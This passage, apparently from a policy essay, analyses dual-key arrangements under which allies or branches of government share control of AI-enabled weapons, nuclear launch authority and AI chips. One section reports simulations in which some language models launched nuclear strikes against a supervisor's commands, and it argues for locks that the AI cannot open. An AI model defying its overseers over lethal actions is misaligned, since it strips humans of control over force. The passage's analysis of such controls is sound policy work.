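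An ally's key that slowed the strikes might have hurt the campaign less than commanders would expect. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Nobody can say how a slower campaign would have gone, but the number of targets struck is a poor measure of how much an ally's key would have set it back.

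### What states have promised about human control

Governments have mostly responded to worries about speed by promising to keep a person involved, and their firmest promises concern nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects these promises. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the weapon can attack without that person's input.

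The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in August 2022 to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in May 2026, promising a human in the loop "in all cases". India and Pakistan have also endorsed the principle. Russia told a 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

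As of July the nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) called for more clarity about how human oversight would work in each nuclear-related task. This is difficult partly because nuclear command overlaps with conventional command. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* describes a planned American network that would use AI to process battlefield data and offer commanders a list of possible responses, with links to nuclear command where appropriate. A president could then make the decision personally but base it on software's assessment of the situation.

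None of these promises amounts to a second key, because everyone involved can answer to the same government, as with the two-person rule. A shared force would need a person from each side, and each person would need some information that did not come from the other side's software.

There is less to build on for conventional weapons. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a week of United Nations talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but without a commitment to binding rules. Midway through the talks, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that had supported a binding instrument. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Two allies that wanted a shared key would have to write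 their own definitions.

### Other places to put the key

Two governments could put a dual-key lock on something larger and slower than a single strike. The table compares five places for that lock with a key on each strike. Its times are rough inferences from the nuclear and coalition cases, since no public test of such a scheme exists.

| Key on | What a refusal blocks | How soon consent is needed | If one holder is silent or cut off |
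|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | One attack | Seconds to minutes | The strike does not happen |
| Each operation | A whole campaign or raid | Hours to weeks | No new operation starts, but one under way continues |
| A standing authorisation that lapses | Everything it covers, once it expires | By a known deadline | The force continues until the deadline, then stops |
| A class of weapon | Long-range missiles, for example | Minutes to days | That class stays locked and the rest can fight |
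| Changes to limits | New areas, targets or software | Hours to weeks | The old limits stay in force |
| Leaving base | Movement out of agreed areas | Minutes under attack, otherwise days | Units at base stay there, but those already out are unaffected |

Requiring a second key for each operation comes closest to the old British promise of joint decision. Ministers would decide whether to go to war, as they should. But one consent can cover too much. An ally that approved the February attack on Iran as a single operation would have approved 13,000 strikes, and it would still have been in the war nearly nine months later.

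NSCAI, a commission that advised the American government on AI, argued in 2021 that one human authorisation can cover a group of targets, with the weapon completing the later steps by itself. It added that a weapon operating for a long time in a fast-changing place, such as a city, may need authorisation more often. NSCAI was concerned with human accountability, but the same reasoning supports putting a time limit on a shared authorisation. Each government would then have to decide again whether it agreed, and its partner could not treat months of silence as consent.

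A key on a class of weapon is closest to the original nuclear lock. Allies could lock long-range missiles and leave short-range weapons free. This works best for scarce, expensive weapons that someone can guard and count. Its weakness is that a partner denied the missiles might send several hundred cheap drones instead. The two sides would also need to tell locked weapons from free ones. Hatz cites Hickey, who argues from the treaty on the SS-20 missile that designers should make restricted AI systems technically distinguishable from permitted ones.

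Consent is less urgent for changes to limits than for strikes, because the force keeps working within its existing limits if a partner does not respond. The partners could agree that either may narrow the limits alone but that both must consent to widen them. This protects a government well if the original limits are tight, but a government that accepts loose limits gives up most of its veto at the start. Software updates complicate the arrangement, because a force whose enemy has found a way to fool its sensors may need a fix within hours. A partner that could delay every fix would have the kind of slow control over the whole force that critics fear from the F-35's suppliers. The second key should therefore cover only updates that change what the force may do, although engineers from the two countries would often disagree about which updates those are.

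A second key that controls whether forces can leave their base requires the least trust in software, because fuel stores, gates and runways are visible. It has the same limits as Britain's informal veto over cruise missiles, and it doesn't restrict planning software, which can be used without anything leaving a base.

Two allies could combine these keys. They might require joint consent for an operation, set that consent to expire every few days, and keep long-range missiles under a separate lock. But each added key is another way for the force to fail when both governments want it to work.

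### When a key-holder is silent

A machine cannot distinguish a partner that refuses to renew from one that has lost its communications, so the designers must decide beforehand what the force does in both cases.

If an automated force stops when it loses contact with its key-holders, an enemy can defeat it by attacking them. Jamming is already routine in Ukraine. *In Ukraine, a new Arsenal of Killer A.I. Drones is Being Born* (Chivers, 2025) describes Russian jammers twice defeating ordinary attack drones by breaking the radio link to the pilot. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* explains that militaries value autonomous drones because they need no such link. A key that required live contact with two capitals would make these drones vulnerable to jamming again, and an enemy would target the capital with the poorer communications.

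If the force keeps operating after it loses contact, the veto is weak, and the stronger partner has a reason to let contact fail. That partner could cut the line and blame the enemy. Even an honest partner might be slow to repair the connection if the other was about to use it to refuse.

Keeping a nuclear bomb locked by default is less disruptive than locking a force that patrols a border or intercepts drones, because that force is needed every hour, while on almost every day nobody wants to use the bomb.

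If an authorisation lapses unless both partners renew it, the force can still run for a time after one of them stops renewing. If each permission lasts a time T and the partners renew it at intervals of r, the force can run for between T − r and T longer. With a seven-day permission renewed daily, that would be six to seven days. At the average pace of the Iran war, the force would hit another 2,000 to 2,400 targets in that time. With a 24-hour permission renewed every 12 hours, it would hit about 170 to 340.

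Shorter permissions make the force stop more often. Suppose again that each of two holders has a 95% chance of being reachable at any attempt. With one-day permissions and one attempt a day, the chance of at least one stoppage in ten days is about 64% (1 − 0.9025¹⁰). With three-day permissions and daily attempts, the force stops only if three attempts in a row fail, which has a chance below 1% over the same period. These figures assume that failures are independent. A cyberattack that kept one capital offline for three days would stop the force under either rule.

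The partners could add a signal that cancels the permission immediately. A government still in contact with the force could then stop it without waiting for the deadline. If someone blocked the signal, the permission would still expire at the deadline.

The partners also need to define "stop," because an aircraft cannot switch off in flight. When permission lapsed, the force could first stop launching new attacks across the border, then return to its own territory and only defend it. An enemy that silenced a key-holder would gain less if the force kept defending itself, and the silenced partner would know that the force was not spreading the war in its name. These limits matter as much as the key, because the force would follow them throughout a long breakdown.

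### A separate rule for self-defence

No government would accept a force that had to wait for a foreign minister's approval while missiles were incoming. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to American cockpits over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That is too short for a second government's approval to be useful. Canada accepted a similar argument in 1965, when it agreed to the emergency bypass for air defence.

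Automated defence is also old. ARI points out that Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx (a rapid-firing gun that protects ships) can engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot. So can Harpy-type munitions, which circle until they find a target. But Harpy is used to attack, so a weapon's ability to work without a human does not make its use defensive.

A workable exemption could cover objects in flight towards the force or the territory it protects, but not whoever launched them. Attacking the launch site may be militarily sensible, and lawyers may call it self-defence, but it carries the war into another country, which is the kind of decision the second key is meant to control. Without that limit, a commander could send the force somewhere dangerous, wait for someone to shoot at it, and then fight without asking the partner. The drawback is that the force might have to absorb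 repeated attacks while two governments discussed a reply. They could reduce that risk by agreeing on some replies in advance, but they would give up their veto over those replies.

Defensive fire can kill civilians too. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. If neither partner can review such shots beforehand, both should at least see the records afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever makes the decision. If an exemption for defensive fire expired like any other permission, a partner that found misuse in the records could refuse to renew it unchanged.

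### Whether the lock would bind

If a lock is just an instruction to the AI, it works only if the AI obeys. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 language models and found that some would launch nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Those models are now old, and a simulation is a weak guide to how a deployed system would behave. Still, whatever the true rate of disobedience, it is sensible to put the lock where the AI cannot open it.

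For munitions, this might mean a fuse that stayed inert until it had verified two digital signatures, one from each government, on a message setting out the permitted area and time. Copying the software would not enable anyone to forge a signature. The fuse would need a clock and position data that nobody could falsify, which is hard to guarantee under jamming. Like the locks of the 1960s, the fuse would only delay a partner, who could eventually replace it.

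Such a lock would also not control the AI's advice. Software that selects the targets and writes the summary can influence both key-holders at once without unlocking anything. An article in War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems even with humans in the decision loop, and proposes that nuclear states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. American designers already work to such a figure for warheads, but nobody yet knows how to measure that probability convincingly for an automated force.

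The remaining condition is that neither partner can replace the AI alone. On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its products, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Washington Institute reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven during the war. A refusal by a supplier or an ally works as a veto as long as the other party cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

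A partner shut out of the shared software may find it fairly easy to replace. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), many military AI systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, so the partner would not have to start from nothing. If it also owned the drones and munitions, it could install its own system, and the second key would no longer control them. That would defeat every arrangement in the table. An ally's key is most valuable when it covers something that would take its partner longer to replace than the war is likely to last.

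## 2025–2026: Joint control between allied states

NATO's members jointly own AI software for planning and running a war, but the weapons it would help direct belong to individual governments. In March 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven for SACEUR's headquarters, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, and NATO has cleared it for real missions as well as exercises, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

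In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, Rozouvan reports that the American colonel who directs the project describes the system as NATO-owned, with NATO's data on NATO's servers. It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so one AI company's refusal would probably not stop it. NATO still depends on Palantir, an American company, for the platform itself.

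In its announcement, NATO promised to respect national sovereignty but set out no procedure for a member to withdraw its consent. A member could perhaps withhold its data. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, said that NATO's systems cryptographically bind each country's control over its data to the data itself. If so, a government might be able to block access to data it had already shared, though SACEUR's staff would still know what they had read.

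The alliance also owns a fleet of AWACS radar aircraft, which fly with mixed crews under SACEUR's command. In 2011 Germany pulled its crew members off AWACS flights over the Mediterranean to stay out of NATO's air war over Libya. Crews from other countries kept the aircraft flying, and Germany could not stop them even though it partly owned the fleet. If software had done the crews' work, Germany would have had nobody to withdraw.

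### Weapons that fire across borders

NATO is now planning a network in which one country's sensors could set off another country's weapons. A planner at US Army Europe and Africa led development of the concept, called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (Manea, 2026, *Interview with Sam Rosenberg*). The concept includes a zone along the border with Russia and Belarus where only unmanned systems would operate at the start of a war.

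C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026) quotes Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command as saying the sensors should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". An effector is a weapon or anything else that acts on a target. For example, a microphone in Latvia might detect a drone and a launcher in Lithuania fire at it. Gent said one obstacle was that allies differ over how far to let autonomous sensors fire weapons.

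General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, said in January 2026 that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to Space War. He did not specify which country the responsible person would come from. According to UNN's *Deterring Russia NATO creates a robotic zone on the borders with Russia*, he also said that each member would have to decide for itself on the scheme.

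Members still set their own rules for how and where NATO may use their weapons, and some allies complain that these differing rules slow the response to drones. In June Politico, relayed by European Pravda, reported that governments were expected to give SACEUR more freedom before their July summit. He would be able to move equipment around the alliance and set its readiness without formal approval. A government could accept this and keep its veto over firing, because the new powers only cover preparing weapons. But it would lose an early chance to object, much as Britain did when it approved the emergency dispersal of cruise missiles in advance.

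*Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reports that an American general was putting a new air defence plan into effect by September. The plan does not by itself show that governments have lifted their restrictions. *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October SACEUR was working on a strategy to defeat a Russian attack quickly, with a large role for drones and AI.

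The first part of the border network, which is meant to stop drones, should be ready for initial use in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). An American general described the wider aim as "One kill web, nation-to-nation" (quoted in Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). NATO's commanders are trying to reduce the number of approvals they need, so a proposal for new mutual vetoes would conflict with current policy.

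### Chips that need several states' approval

The most detailed designs for joint control of AI are for chips in data centres, not armed forces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. The manufacturer would install the approving states' public keys during assembly, and the chip would then accept new rules only with the required digital signatures.

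In the basic version, every approving state must sign each update, so each has a veto. An update lasts perhaps three months, after which the chip locks unless it has received another. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

The alternative is a k-of-n rule, under which a majority or supermajority of votes can change the rules and some states may have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie argue that if every approver has a veto, nobody can turn the rules against one of them, but the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will allow. Under a k-of-n rule, one reluctant state cannot block a safety measure, but a majority could throttle a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to make it share its technology. For this reason, they expect major states to insist on a veto.

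A state can also get a veto under a k-of-n rule if it has enough votes. If there are 12 votes and a change needs 8, a state with 5 can block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie's formula, n − k, gives 4, which is one vote too few.)

Expiry makes a veto more powerful, since a state that refuses to sign can eventually shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could demand excessive concessions in return for signing. The danger is greater if that state has secretly found a way around the lock, because its own chips would keep working while the others' stopped.

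Letting approvers extend the old rules reduces this danger but creates new ones. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three approvers, two could refuse to sign until the third gave them what they wanted.

### The fallback for an outvoted state

A chip whose rules expire could revert to a restrictive baseline instead of locking completely. The baseline would always allow small-scale computation, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A state that lost a vote under a k-of-n rule could refuse the new rules and operate under the baseline, which would make it easier for states to give up a veto. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of the most advanced AI research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline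 to be very hard to build into early versions.

They also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. That would protect chip owners from abusive new restrictions, but it would suit an armed force badly, because a government that had once agreed to strikes across a border could never withdraw its agreement.

Aarne and Petrie discuss putting their chips in military drones, but call the idea "quite speculative". Engineers would have to turn an arms control promise into rules a chip could check. They would also have to stop the drone's owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war began, and let other states verify this without learning too much about the drone.

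One hardware design in the scheme would suit two allies better than the rest of it. If two blocs did not trust each other's chips, each could build its own security processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Both processors would need a tamper-proof case that both blocs trusted, perhaps one bloc's case inside the other's. This resembles the two keys on the Thor missile, except that a fault in either country's processor would look the same as a refusal.

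### A draft treaty with American and Chinese vetoes

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI that greatly surpasses humans. The treaty would restrict AI training and research but does not deal with the command of armed forces.

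A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. If the two disagreed about a change, the existing rules would stay in force. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that handled daily business. That body's director could change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

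The draft also contains a real dual key. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The draft bans larger runs and does not restrict smaller ones.

The draft also requires the council to agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Each country would still have its own intelligence services, which the draft relies on heavily. Allies sharing a force could avoid the veto problem by letting either one order an inspection alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet the political will for such a treaty.

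Deadlock does much less harm under this treaty than it would in a war. If the inspectors disagree, a company trains its model later or not at all, which is what the treaty's supporters would want in a doubtful case. If two allies disagree while an enemy is advancing, they may lose territory. For jointly controlled forces, the consensus rule is therefore best suited to slow decisions, such as changing a force's limits, and least suited to individual strikes. The 30-day emergency power would also suit these forces if it only allowed the allies to tighten limits.

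### Jointly governed AI projects

States could also build advanced AI together. Aarne and Petrie suggest concentrating all frontier development in one international project and using special chips to verify that nobody is working outside it. They say this would be politically demanding but think it might grow out of arrangements for sharing models or for mutual vetoes. Under one such veto, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They expect states to use this power as leverage in negotiations rather than exercise it regularly. Scher and colleagues treat a cautious, globally monitored project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions they propose.

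Building a model together does not give the partners joint control over its use. Aarne and Petrie describe a form of sharing in which other states could run a leading model privately and nobody could take it away from them. This would protect an ally from being cut off during a war, but it would not stop a partner from using the same model to start a war. Other proposals have still less to do with joint command. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes chip licences and limits on computation so that governments can halt dangerous training.

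### Two allies and one drone force

Suppose two allies pay equally for a force of several thousand armed drones. One borders a hostile power, and the other is a thousand kilometres away. Either ally can initially order the force into action alone, but they are considering requiring both to consent. This case and its figures are invented to show the allies' incentives.

Each ally has two fears, which political scientists call entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment means being drawn into a partner's war, and abandonment means being left without help in one's own. A mutual veto reduces the danger of entrapment and increases the danger of abandonment. An ally gains from the rule if

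(chance of an unwanted operation × harm from it) > (chance that the partner blocks a needed operation × harm from that).

Suppose that losing a war at home is a harm of 100 for the border state. Over ten years, the border state has a 10% chance of being attacked, and the distant state would refuse consent in one attack out of five, so the chance of abandonment is 2%.

| | Border state | Distant state |
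|---|---|---|
| Entrapment avoided | 3% × 30 = 0.9 | 5% × 40 = 2.0 |
| Abandonment risked | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 1% × 50 = 0.5 |
| Net effect of the veto | −1.1 | +1.5 |

The distant state wants the veto and the border state doesn't, which fits Majnemer's expectation that Poland and the Baltic states would care more about a credible threat than about consensus. With these figures, the border state would gain from the veto only if it estimated the chance of a refusal during an attack at less than 9%, because 10% × 9% × 100 = 0.9.

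The two states could still make a deal, since the distant state gains more than the border state loses. The distant state could pay for more than half the force, or station soldiers near the border. The soldiers might be worth more than the money, because a government whose own troops were under fire would be less likely to refuse.

A better solution would be to let the border state use the force freely on and over its own territory. Suppose this removes three-quarters of the border state's abandonment risk, leaving 0.5, and that the distant state avoids 1.6 of entrapment instead of 2.0, because a defensive battle can spread. The border state then nets +0.4 and the distant state +1.1, so both gain without any payment.

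That bargain depends on the allies agreeing about where defence ends. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told C4ISRNET that because Estonia wants no Russian soldiers on its territory, the zone in which drones destroy everything that moves could conceivably lie on the Russian side of the border. An Estonian commander could reasonably call this defence, but a distant ally might see it as the kind of attack it had wanted to be able to veto.

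### How a key-holder could extract concessions

Now suppose the border state is under attack and the force's permission to strike across the border expires tonight. Each day without those strikes does 10 units of harm to the border state and 1 to the distant state. The distant state could ask for a trade concession or a say in the peace terms, and the border state would be better off accepting any demand that did it less than 10 units of harm a day. Although both allies have the same formal veto, the one that suffers less from deadlock has the advantage in bargaining.

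In peacetime the border state may have more leverage, because the drones depend on its land and bases. It could demand money for access, as Turkey bargained for military aid when the Jupiters left. This leverage mostly disappears once an attack begins, since the border state can hardly threaten to close bases that it needs to survive.

A fallback would limit what the distant state could demand in exchange for its permission. If the force could still strike a short distance over the border after the permission expired, the border state's loss might fall from 10 a day to 3, and it would refuse any demand that would leave it worse off than that loss. This is the military counterpart of the baseline rules for chips. It would also weaken the veto, since the distant state would have consented in advance to the short-range strikes.

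Two allies cannot use the majority extension that Aarne and Petrie propose, because a majority of two requires both. Either one ally can extend the old permission alone, which removes the other's power to end it, or both must sign, which brings back the problem of concessions. A third ally could break the tie under a 2-of-3 rule, but any of the three could then find itself at war after losing a vote.

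### Why either ally might build its own force

Keeping some drones it could use without consent would protect the border state against a refusal and reduce what its partner could demand in a crisis. It would also remove much of the veto's benefit to the distant state. If those drones could carry out 80% of the operations that the distant state feared, the entrapment it avoids through the veto would fall from 2.0 to 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 it risks through abandonment, so it would no longer want the veto either.

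Real border states already have such weapons. Murray noted that Estonia was buying more Chunmoo rocket launchers, which have a range of 290 kilometres. A shared key on a drone force would not stop Estonia from firing those rockets into Russia, and Russia might retaliate against both owners of the drones.

The distant state might also build a private force, to act in other regions where its partner had no interest. Each would then put less money into the shared force. The allies could prevent this by agreeing to limit their private long-range weapons, but a border state would be giving up its insurance. They could also make the shared force so much larger than anything either could afford alone that private drones would be a poor substitute. The second approach seems more likely to last, though cheaper drones would gradually weaken it.

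### Whether allies should want it

A mutual veto would work worst in the kind of attack that eastern commanders worry about most. Murray said NATO's hardest challenge would be a small Russian land grab, made on the gamble that the alliance would not react. Distant governments would be most tempted to wait then, because little territory would be at stake and the danger of a wider war would be large. Russia could also stop a jointly controlled force without defeating it, by threatening the more nervous of the two governments until that government withheld consent. By the time the allies agreed, Russian troops might have dug in. This is a strong reason for a border state to reject any veto over the defence of its own territory.

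A distant ally would want a veto mainly because automation removes the practical veto it now has through its own crews. If another country's sensors can trigger its launcher through a shared network, the ally keeps its power to refuse only if that power is built into the software or the launcher. A cautious government that cannot get such a guarantee may keep its weapons out of the network. NATO faced a similar choice over Kosovo, where the allies' restrictions slowed the campaign but may have been necessary for them to take part.

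The objection about delay is convincing for defence at home but much weaker for long-range strikes with jointly owned weapons. Those strikes pose most of the risk of entrapment, and more of them can wait for a second government's decision. Two allies would therefore do best to leave local defence to the ally under attack and require both keys for pooled weapons that reach deep into another country. A border state could accept that rule if it had enough weapons of its own to hold its ground while its partner decided.

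## 1970s–2026: Sharing a veto between branches of government

An ally that shares a force has its own army and capital, so its partner cannot easily arrest the people who hold the ally's key. A legislature or a court has no such protection from the force it has to restrain. Nuclear sharing divides control between states, so it offers no precedent for dividing control between branches of one government. The nearest precedents inside one state are American proposals to require the president to get someone else's consent before using nuclear weapons first, none of which Congress has adopted.

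### How an American president orders a nuclear attack

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the president first talks to advisers in an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command, which runs the long-range nuclear forces, explains the options. The advisers may object, but the president does not need their approval. In exercises and real alerts, key advisers have often failed to join the call in time.

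A Pentagon command centre then asks the president for a code. If the code is right, the centre sends an order directly to the crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers. The order gives the war plan, the time of attack, an unlock code and an authentication code. The crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe. Up to 400 land-based missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president gave the order.

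The two-person rule can stop one crew member from launching alone. But the order gives no reasons, so the crew can judge only whether it is authentic. Even that check is limited, because the command centres hold all the codes in the order and the crews assume that the president gave it. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that there is no two-man rule "at the very top". According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, a second official, probably the defense secretary, must confirm that the person giving the order is the president. Blair says the defense secretary has no such role, but on either account nobody else has to agree that the attack is wise.

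Officers are supposed to refuse an unlawful order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in November 2017 that the military "does not blindly follow orders" and that he and other senior leaders had to make sure nuclear orders were lawful (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Blair doubts that this duty would stop a president. Strategic Command would receive the launch order at the same time as the crews, so a cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late. Military lawyers have also approved the war plans in advance, which makes it harder for an officer to call one illegal when the order comes.

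Officials have sometimes improvised a check on the president. During the Watergate scandal, the secretaries of defense and state reportedly told the Pentagon to ask them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022) describes a similar crisis involving the speaker of the House and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Such a check depends on who is in office and leaves officers to decide which civilian to obey.

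### A veto for congressional leaders

In 1972 Senator J. William Fulbright proposed that the president should need Congress's explicit approval to use nuclear weapons first, unless Congress had declared war. Stone (1984) recounts in *Common Ground* that the Senate rejected this by 68 votes to 10, partly because nobody had raised it earlier in committee. Jeremy Stone directed the Federation of American Scientists, which drafted its own bill in 1975 after the defense secretary threatened to use nuclear weapons if North Korea attacked the South.

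A House subcommittee took up the subject that winter. It requested the Congressional Research Service study *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (1975), which described who could order nuclear use in the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China. It then held hearings, which the House Committee on International Relations published as *First use of nuclear weapons preserving responsible control* (1976). No law followed, and neither chamber's foreign affairs committee returned to the subject for 41 years.

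Stone argued in 1984 that a president should need majority consent from a special committee of Congress to use nuclear weapons first. The president could still respond alone once someone else had used them. The version of the bill reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) lists 12 committee members: the speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the senior member from each party on four committees dealing with defence and foreign affairs.

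The list always produces six members from each party. A president would need seven of the 12 votes, including at least one from the opposition. Six refusals would block a request, so either party could veto nuclear use if its members voted together. Absences would make consent harder, because the bill requires a majority of the whole committee, not just of those present. If one member of each party were out of reach, seven of the remaining ten would have to agree.

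The secretary of state would then certify the result to the defense secretary, an arrangement Stone called a "two-key system". The president can dismiss a secretary of state, so this second key would be weak by itself. But 12 legislators would know how they had voted, so a false certificate would be much easier to expose than bad advice.

Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations gave the opening address at a 1985 conference on Stone's plan. He thought legislators would be less prone to groupthink than advisers who serve "at the whim of the President". He also found it ironic that presidents had promised to consult NATO allies before using nuclear weapons in Europe but had made no such arrangement with Congress.

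### A declaration of war or two signatures

The Markey–Lieu bill, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in September 2016, would go further than Stone's. Mulligan (2017) explains in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* that the bill would prohibit a first nuclear strike unless Congress had passed a declaration of war that expressly authorised one. A general authorisation to use force, such as the one Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, would not be enough. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War.

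The bill would change the law but not the launch procedure. A president who broke it would still have the codes, and crews would still receive a valid order. In this respect it resembles the promises of joint decision that Britain and Italy obtained, though it might have more force, because American officers swear to uphold the law and a clear ban would give them firmer grounds for refusing. Blair points out that even under the bill, once Congress had authorised nuclear use, the president could still make a terrible decision after the crisis had changed.

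*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposed a check within the executive branch. Before a first strike, the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. The requirement would not apply when an enemy was attacking. Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent a reckless launch, but they also worried that officers might disobey a legitimate order or that hackers might send a false one. The certifications could help with all three problems.

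The president can dismiss both certifying officials. In October 1973 the top two officials at the Justice Department refused Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate and left office, but the next in line carried it out. Suppose one candidate in five would certify an unlawful strike. A president who could keep replacing the attorney general would have a 67% chance of finding a willing one within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance within ten. Each replacement would take time and attract attention, which might stop an impulsive order but not a patient president.

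The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (2018) describes a plan that avoids this weakness by requiring both the vice president and the speaker of the House to consent. The president cannot dismiss either of them, though both may belong to the president's party.

None of this persuaded Congress. The Markey–Lieu bill gathered 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, and the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that it lacked the bipartisan support it needed. The group was still urging Congress to restrain the president in April 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Must Restrain the Trump Administration from Nuclear Weapons First Use* (2026).

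Foreign practice gives limited guidance. According to War on the Rocks, almost all nuclear states claim some form of two-person rule, and many give a role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear. Russia's president appoints the two defence officials who must act with him. India's government announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use, but did not explain how the council would decide. In both countries, everyone involved belongs to the executive.

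### The constitutional dispute

The American Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies and make rules for them. Opponents of a congressional check argue that choosing a weapon is a battlefield decision. One lawyer quoted by Mulligan compares a ban on a particular weapon to Congress ordering a unit from one hill to another. Supporters reply that Congress can refuse to provide nuclear weapons, so it must also have the lesser power to set terms for their use.

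The courts have not settled this. Under their usual test, which comes from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, a president's power is weakest when he defies an act of Congress. He can then prevail only if the Constitution gives the power to him alone. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations. But judges have often refused to decide wartime disputes between the two branches. Congress's case is probably weakest after an attack on the United States itself. The Markey–Lieu bill would restrict the president even then, unless the attack was nuclear.

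The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* also casts doubt on Stone's committee. The Court ruled that one chamber of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself. To do that, Congress has to pass a law through both chambers and present it to the president. If a whole chamber cannot veto an executive decision, a committee of 12 seems even less entitled to do so.

Stone replied that *Chadha* concerned ordinary regulation, for which Congress has time to legislate, whereas a decision to use nuclear weapons could not wait that long. At the 1985 conference, the law professor Allan Ides treated the plan as a lawful ban on first use that a committee was permitted to lift. John Norton Moore, another law professor, thought that Congress could not delegate such a power to a committee and doubted that it could even impose the ban. William Banks sided with Ides, and *First use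 of nuclear weapons* also argues that neither *Chadha* nor the Constitution rules out committee approval.

The Markey–Lieu bill avoids the *Chadha* problem by having the whole Congress decide, but that would be slower. Betts and Waxman avoid it by leaving Congress out of the individual decision. They also argue that their rule would help the commander-in-chief by ensuring that people carried out his orders properly. The proposal that gives Congress a quick veto is therefore the hardest of these to defend in court.

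### Speed and secrecy

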